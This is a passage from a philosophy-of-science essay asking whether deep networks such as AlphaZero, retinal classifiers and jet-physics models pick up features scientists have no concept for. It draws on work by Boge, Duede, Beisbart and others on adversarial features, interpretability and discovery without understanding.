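Kieval argues in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation* that generic networks, which are built with little theory about their subject, don't meet the usual conditions for scientific representation. Scientists usually learn from a model by interpreting its parts and reasoning about them, but with a generic network they only read off the prediction. He worries that relaxing the conditions until any inference from a network's output counts would make the idea of scientific representation trivial. He thinks that probes and interventions explain the network but don't give people a representation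 they can use to reason about the world.

Kieval would accept theory built into the architecture. AlphaFold2, which predicts protein structures, makes its estimated distances between amino acids obey the triangle inequality, so the distance from A to C can't exceed the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. This constraint gives scientists some reason to trust that the network tracks real structure, but only for what the theory already covers. If a network picked out a feature that no theory covers, nobody could have designed its architecture around that feature.

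### Functional concept proxies

Boge (2024) says in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem* that networks probably don't have concepts but can develop functional concept proxies. A proxy is a part of a network that plays the same causal roles as a concept in one set of tasks, but fails to in some task outside it.

Boge's standard for concepts is fairly modest. They must be stable enough to reuse, open to revision, and combinable with other concepts. A dog that treats another dog sometimes as a hunting partner and sometimes as a threat seems to combine its concept of that dog with two other concepts. Consciousness may also matter, but Boge's argument doesn't depend entirely on it.

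Boge's evidence for proxies includes a 2018 study by Bau and colleagues of a network that generated images. They found units whose activity matched the presence of trees, and the more of these units they switched off, the fewer trees the network drew. The units therefore played part of the role that the concept of a tree plays when a person draws one. But other units produced meaningless patches, such as greyish-violet smudges. A person wouldn't learn that smudges belong in a bedroom, so Boge concludes that the network had learned correlations between pixels rather than a concept of beds.

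The definition is very permissive. Boge accepts that an automatic door presumably has a proxy for "person", though only because its designers built one in. He considers deep networks special because they develop proxies on their own. But almost any learned detector that works in some tasks and fails in others would qualify, including a brightness threshold for snow. Calling something a proxy is therefore informative only if researchers also say which tasks it covers.

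Later experiments on language models test this more directly. The country swaps by Gurnee and colleagues often failed, but the successful ones show that a model can combine the same representation with different questions. Boge also argues that training on a single loss is unlikely to produce concepts that can be enriched in this way. This argument is less convincing for language models because predicting text about many subjects rewards such combinations.

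### From Clever Hans to Actually Smart Hans

Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with a hoof, but he was responding to subtle cues from his trainer. Boge describes a network that used a similar trick to achieve superhuman scores in a pinball video game. It nudged the virtual table so that the ball rolled back and forth over a scoring switch, without needing the flippers. A real pinball machine would have ended the game after a few strong nudges.

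Boge's "Actually Smart Hans Problem" is the reverse of the Clever Hans problem. A network predicts well because it uses a feature that is widely present in the data and useful for science, but researchers can't recognise the feature and so don't understand why the network succeeds.

SciNet, a network by Iten and colleagues, shows how a network could pick out something for which we have no concept. It learned to predict a pendulum's future position from its past positions, and all the information had to pass through three hidden units. After training, one unit tracked the strength of the damping, another tracked the spring constant, and the third barely responded. The researchers could identify the first two because they knew which constants to plot them against. With an unfamiliar physical system, they might have found responsive units without knowing what to compare them with.

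The problem requires only that the network's output dep
ends on the feature. The network doesn't need to have concepts, or even content in Duede's relational sense. Researchers may fail to recognise a feature because they have overlooked a connection between familiar quantities, because they lack a name for some combination of them, or because their senses don't register the difference at all.

### Telling sex from a photograph of the retina

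In 2018, Poplin and colleagues at Google trained a network on retinal photographs from 284,335 patients and tested it on photographs from 12,026 others and a smaller second set. It distinguished men from women with an AUROC of about 0.97. Eye doctors had not known this was possible. Maps of the pixels that mattered most highlighted the optic disc, the blood vessels and the macula. These are the main visible structures in such a photograph, so the maps revealed very little about how the network told men from women.

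Korot and colleagues (2021) trained another network on 84,743 photographs. Its accuracy was 86.5% on test photographs from the same source and 78.6% on 252 photographs from an eye hospital. Among the hospital photographs, accuracy was 85.4% for healthy eyes and 69.4% for eyes with disease of the fovea, the small pit at the centre of the macula. The result for healthy eyes suggests that the cue isn't specific to one collection of photographs. The lower accuracy for diseased eyes suggests that the fovea matters, though disease could also reduce accuracy in other ways.

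Other researchers looked for differences between male and female eyes that people could measure. Yamashita and colleagues (2020) combined features such as the colour of the retina and the angles of its vessels in 112 healthy eyes, and reached an AUROC of about 0.78. Delavari and colleagues (2023) used visualizations of a trained network to propose 14 possible differences. Nine held up in a second set of photographs, and five of those held up again in a third. For example, male eyes had, on average, longer vessels with more branches and a darker region around the optic disc. The team then taught these features to 26 ophthalmologists, whose accuracy rose significantly from chance level.

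Doctors already had concepts of vessel length and branching, but they didn't know that these features differ by sex. The search hasn't fully explained how the network predicts sex, though. The measured features predict it less accurately than the network does, and Delavari and colleagues showed that the differences exist in eyes but didn't show that the network uses them.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

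Chess provides a better candidate for a new concept. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Schut and colleagues (2025) compared lines of play that AlphaZero's search selected with lines that it explored but rejected. They searched the network's activations for directions along which positions in the selected lines had higher values than positions in the rejected ones.

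Many such directions could be meaningless, so the researchers applied two filters. They trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that exemplified a direction, and kept the direction only if the training helped the weaker version choose the same moves as the full version in new positions. They also kept only directions that they could reconstruct better from activations on AlphaZero's games than from activations on human games.

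Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to solve positions that exemplified the remaining directions. Afterwards they studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new positions. All four improved, by about 6 to 42 percentage points. Each saw only a few dozen positions, so the smallest gain amounts to solving about one more position. There was no comparison group that practised on other positions, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the concepts.

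The grandmasters learned from example positions, without a name or definition for what the positions had in common. If the improvement is real, people can begin to acquire a concept from a network before anyone can put it into words. Schut and colleagues suggest that the concepts may be new partly because AlphaZero applies familiar ideas at different times than human players do, since it doesn't share their habits about which principles matter in a position.

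### Translating a physics network's decisions

Faucett and colleagues (2021) looked for a feature that a network used and physicists had missed. The task was to identify which jets (narrow sprays of particles) came from the decay of a W boson. A network given each jet as an image reached an AUROC of about 0.953, while a network given six standard quantities that physicists use for this task reached about 0.950. The small gap suggested that the images contained information the six quantities left out.

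The researchers searched through a large family of formulas called energy flow polynomials. A simple one is

$$\sum_{i,j} z_i^{\kappa}\,z_j^{\kappa}\,\theta_{ij}^{\beta}$$

where $z_i$ is the share of the jet's momentum that particle $i$ carries, $\theta_{ij}$ is the angle between two particles, and $\kappa$ and $\beta$ set how much momentum and angle count. With both set to 1, two particles that each carry half the momentum at an angle of 0.4 give $2\times0.5\times0.5\times0.4=0.2$. If they fly almost parallel, the value is close to zero.

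To choose a formula, Faucett and colleagues measured how often it ordered jets as the network did. If $f$ is the network's score, $g$ the formula, $x$ a W jet and $x'$ an ordinary one, the agreement is

$$P\big[(f(x)-f(x'))\,(g(x)-g(x'))>0\big]$$

A value of 1 means the two always agree on which jet ranks higher, and unrelated quantities score 0.5. The researchers looked only at pairs of jets that the standard quantities ordered differently from the network, and picked the formula that agreed with the network most often on those pairs. Adding that formula to the six quantities closed the gap.

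The formula had $\kappa=2$, which gives energetic particles extra weight. Physicists tend to avoid such quantities because they are hard to calculate from theory. If a particle with 0.4 of the momentum splits into two parallel particles with 0.2 each, the sum for $\kappa=1$ stays at 0.4. But for $\kappa=2$, the sum of the squares falls from 0.16 to 0.08, so the quantity depends on details of the splitting that theory predicts less reliably.

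Physicists could write this formula in their existing vocabulary but had overlooked it. The search succeeded because the family of formulas was large and contained a suitable one. Räz's worry about a limited list applies here too, because if no formula in the family had closed the gap, the researchers would have known that something was missing but not what it was.

### Are adversarial features real?

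The best candidates for features that people can't perceive come from adversarial examples. These are inputs changed so slightly that they look the same to people, but the change makes a network give a wrong answer. In a well-known case, adding faint noise to an image of a panda made a network classify it as a gibbon. Boge takes such failures as further evidence that networks have proxies rather than concepts.

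Ilyas and colleagues (2019) argued that adversarial changes exploit real patterns. For two classes labelled $y=1$ and $y=-1$, they call a feature $f$ useful if it correlates with the label, so that $\mathbb{E}[y\,f(x)]>0$. It is robustly useful if it still correlates with the label when an adversary picks the worst small change $\delta$ to each input, so that $\mathbb{E}[\min_\delta y\,f(x+\delta)]>0$. A non-robust feature is useful but not robustly useful.

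"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" describes an experiment designed to show that networks can learn features for which we have no concept. The researchers altered a photograph of a dog, for example, until a trained network classified it as a cat, then labelled it "cat", although it still looked like a dog. They trained a new network only on photographs altered and relabelled in this way, and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

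| Training labels | CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) | Restricted ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original labels and photographs | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| New label chosen at random | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| New label always the next class | 43.7 | 64.4 |

Guessing would be right 10% of the time on CIFAR-10. The last row is the most convincing because every class received the label of the next one, so a network that relied on visible features would have learned the wrong answers. The new network must have learned from the faint changes, and what it learned also worked on ordinary photographs.

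Not all adversarial changes exploit useful patterns; some exploit peculiarities of one network. Preetum Nakkiran replied in 2019 with altered images that fooled one network but not others. New networks trained on these images did not learn to classify ordinary photographs.

In 2020, the philosopher Cameron Buckner asked whether even the useful patterns are features of the world. They might be artefacts, which arise from the interaction between a thing and the instrument that records or processes it. Lens flare, for example, isn't an object in front of the camera, but someone who understands it can use it to work out where the sun was. Buckner suggests that scientists need a theory of such artefacts for deep learning before they dismiss these patterns or rely on them.

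He connects this to Nelson Goodman's puzzle about the invented word "grue", which applies to things examined before some future date if they are green, and to other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but the two words lead to different predictions about emeralds examined after that date. Similarly, past success alone can't show which of a network's features will keep working. The tests by Ilyas and colleagues used new photographs from the same collections, so they don't show whether the patterns belong to dogs and cats or to the way people photographed them and stored the images. Photographs from other cameras and sources would be a better test.

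### Discovery without explanation

Boge fears a growing gap between what science can predict and what scientists understand. He thinks networks' lack of real concepts makes this worse, because a network that had them could probably explain its findings to researchers. Language models can now write fluent explanations, but the networks that analyze retinal images and classify particle jets can't. Even if they could, researchers would need evidence that a network had used the features its explanation mentions.

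In his earlier article on opacity, Duede answers such pessimism by distinguishing discovery from justification. A network's opacity is a problem if scientists treat its output as a finding, because they can't examine the reasons behind it. If they use the output only to decide which ideas to pursue, they can justify the resulting claim in other ways.

His clearest example comes from mathematics. Researchers suspected a connection between the geometry of knots and an algebraic quantity called the signature, $\sigma$. They trained a network to predict a knot's signature from its geometry, and it was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. They then measured which inputs affected its accuracy most. Three stood out, and from these the mathematicians defined a new quantity, the natural slope. Their first conjecture failed on specially constructed knots, but they corrected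 it and proved that, for some constant $c$ and every hyperbolic knot $K$,

$$|2\sigma(K)-\mathrm{slope}(K)|\le c\,\mathrm{vol}(K)\,\mathrm{inj}(K)^{-3}$$

where vol and inj are two further geometric quantities, the volume and the injectivity radius. The proof doesn't mention the network, so doubts about the network can't weaken it. The case also shows people forming a new concept in response to a network's success.

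Duede's other example is a network that predicted where earthquake aftershocks would occur with an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.583 for the best available theory. Its predictions followed three known physical quantities that geophysicists had not considered relevant, including the maximum change in shear stress. But in 2019 Mignan and Broccardo matched the network's AUROC using a logistic regression with only two fitted parameters. The network drew attention to a weakness in the theory, but scientists could have found it with a much simpler model.

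This reply shows that opaque networks can still lead to discoveries, but it doesn't close Boge's gap. In both examples, researchers found an account they could understand of what the network had picked up. If they can't find one, they have only a prediction and a reason to keep looking.

Beisbart argues in *Digging deeper with deep learning?* that to understand why something happens, a person needs an explanation that is correct at least in its main points. They must also accept it with good reason and be able to reason with it, for instance about what would happen if conditions were different. A successful prediction alone provides none of this. One of his examples is a set of 32 networks that predicted the weather almost as well as a leading forecasting centre, with almost no meteorology built in. The networks may contain an explanation of a thunderstorm, but scientists who only train and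 run them can't tell whether they do.

Beisbart adds that when researchers find an explanation inside a network, they have often put much of it there. Lemos and colleagues recovered Newton's law of gravitation from a network trained on the orbits of the solar system, but they had built his second and third laws of motion into it. Beisbart calls this "explanation in, explanation out". Vafa and colleagues did not build in these laws, and their networks yielded nonsensical formulas for the force. Beisbart allows that success across an extremely broad range of cases could be evidence that a network contains an explanation, but he thinks present networks are too narrow for this argument.

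By these conditions, the cases in this section produced more discovery than understanding. The ophthalmologists learned that vessels tend to be longer in male eyes, but not why. The grandmasters gained some ability to choose good moves, which Beisbart would probably count as a grasp of the game without an explanation. The mathematicians came closest to understanding, but they had to write the proof themselves.

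### A lasting limit or a delay?

In most of these cases, the lack of a concept seems to have been temporary. Physicists found the missing formula, mathematicians defined the natural slope, and doctors learned to see differences they had overlooked. Boge calls the problem contingent and accepts that interpretability methods can help, but he predicts that they will help less when a network's success depends on many complicated new concepts at once.

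The successes don't rule this out. Researchers are more likely to publish a cue they found than a search that failed, and in each success they had something to guide them, such as a family of formulas or a set of known measurements. The retinal network is the best evidence that something can remain unexplained, because the features people have identified still don't account for its accuracy. The rest of its accuracy may come from another feature that nobody has thought to measure, or from hundreds of slight differences in colour and shape, each of which a doctor could describe. In the second case, doctors would have all the concepts they need but couldn't combine so many weak clues by eye.
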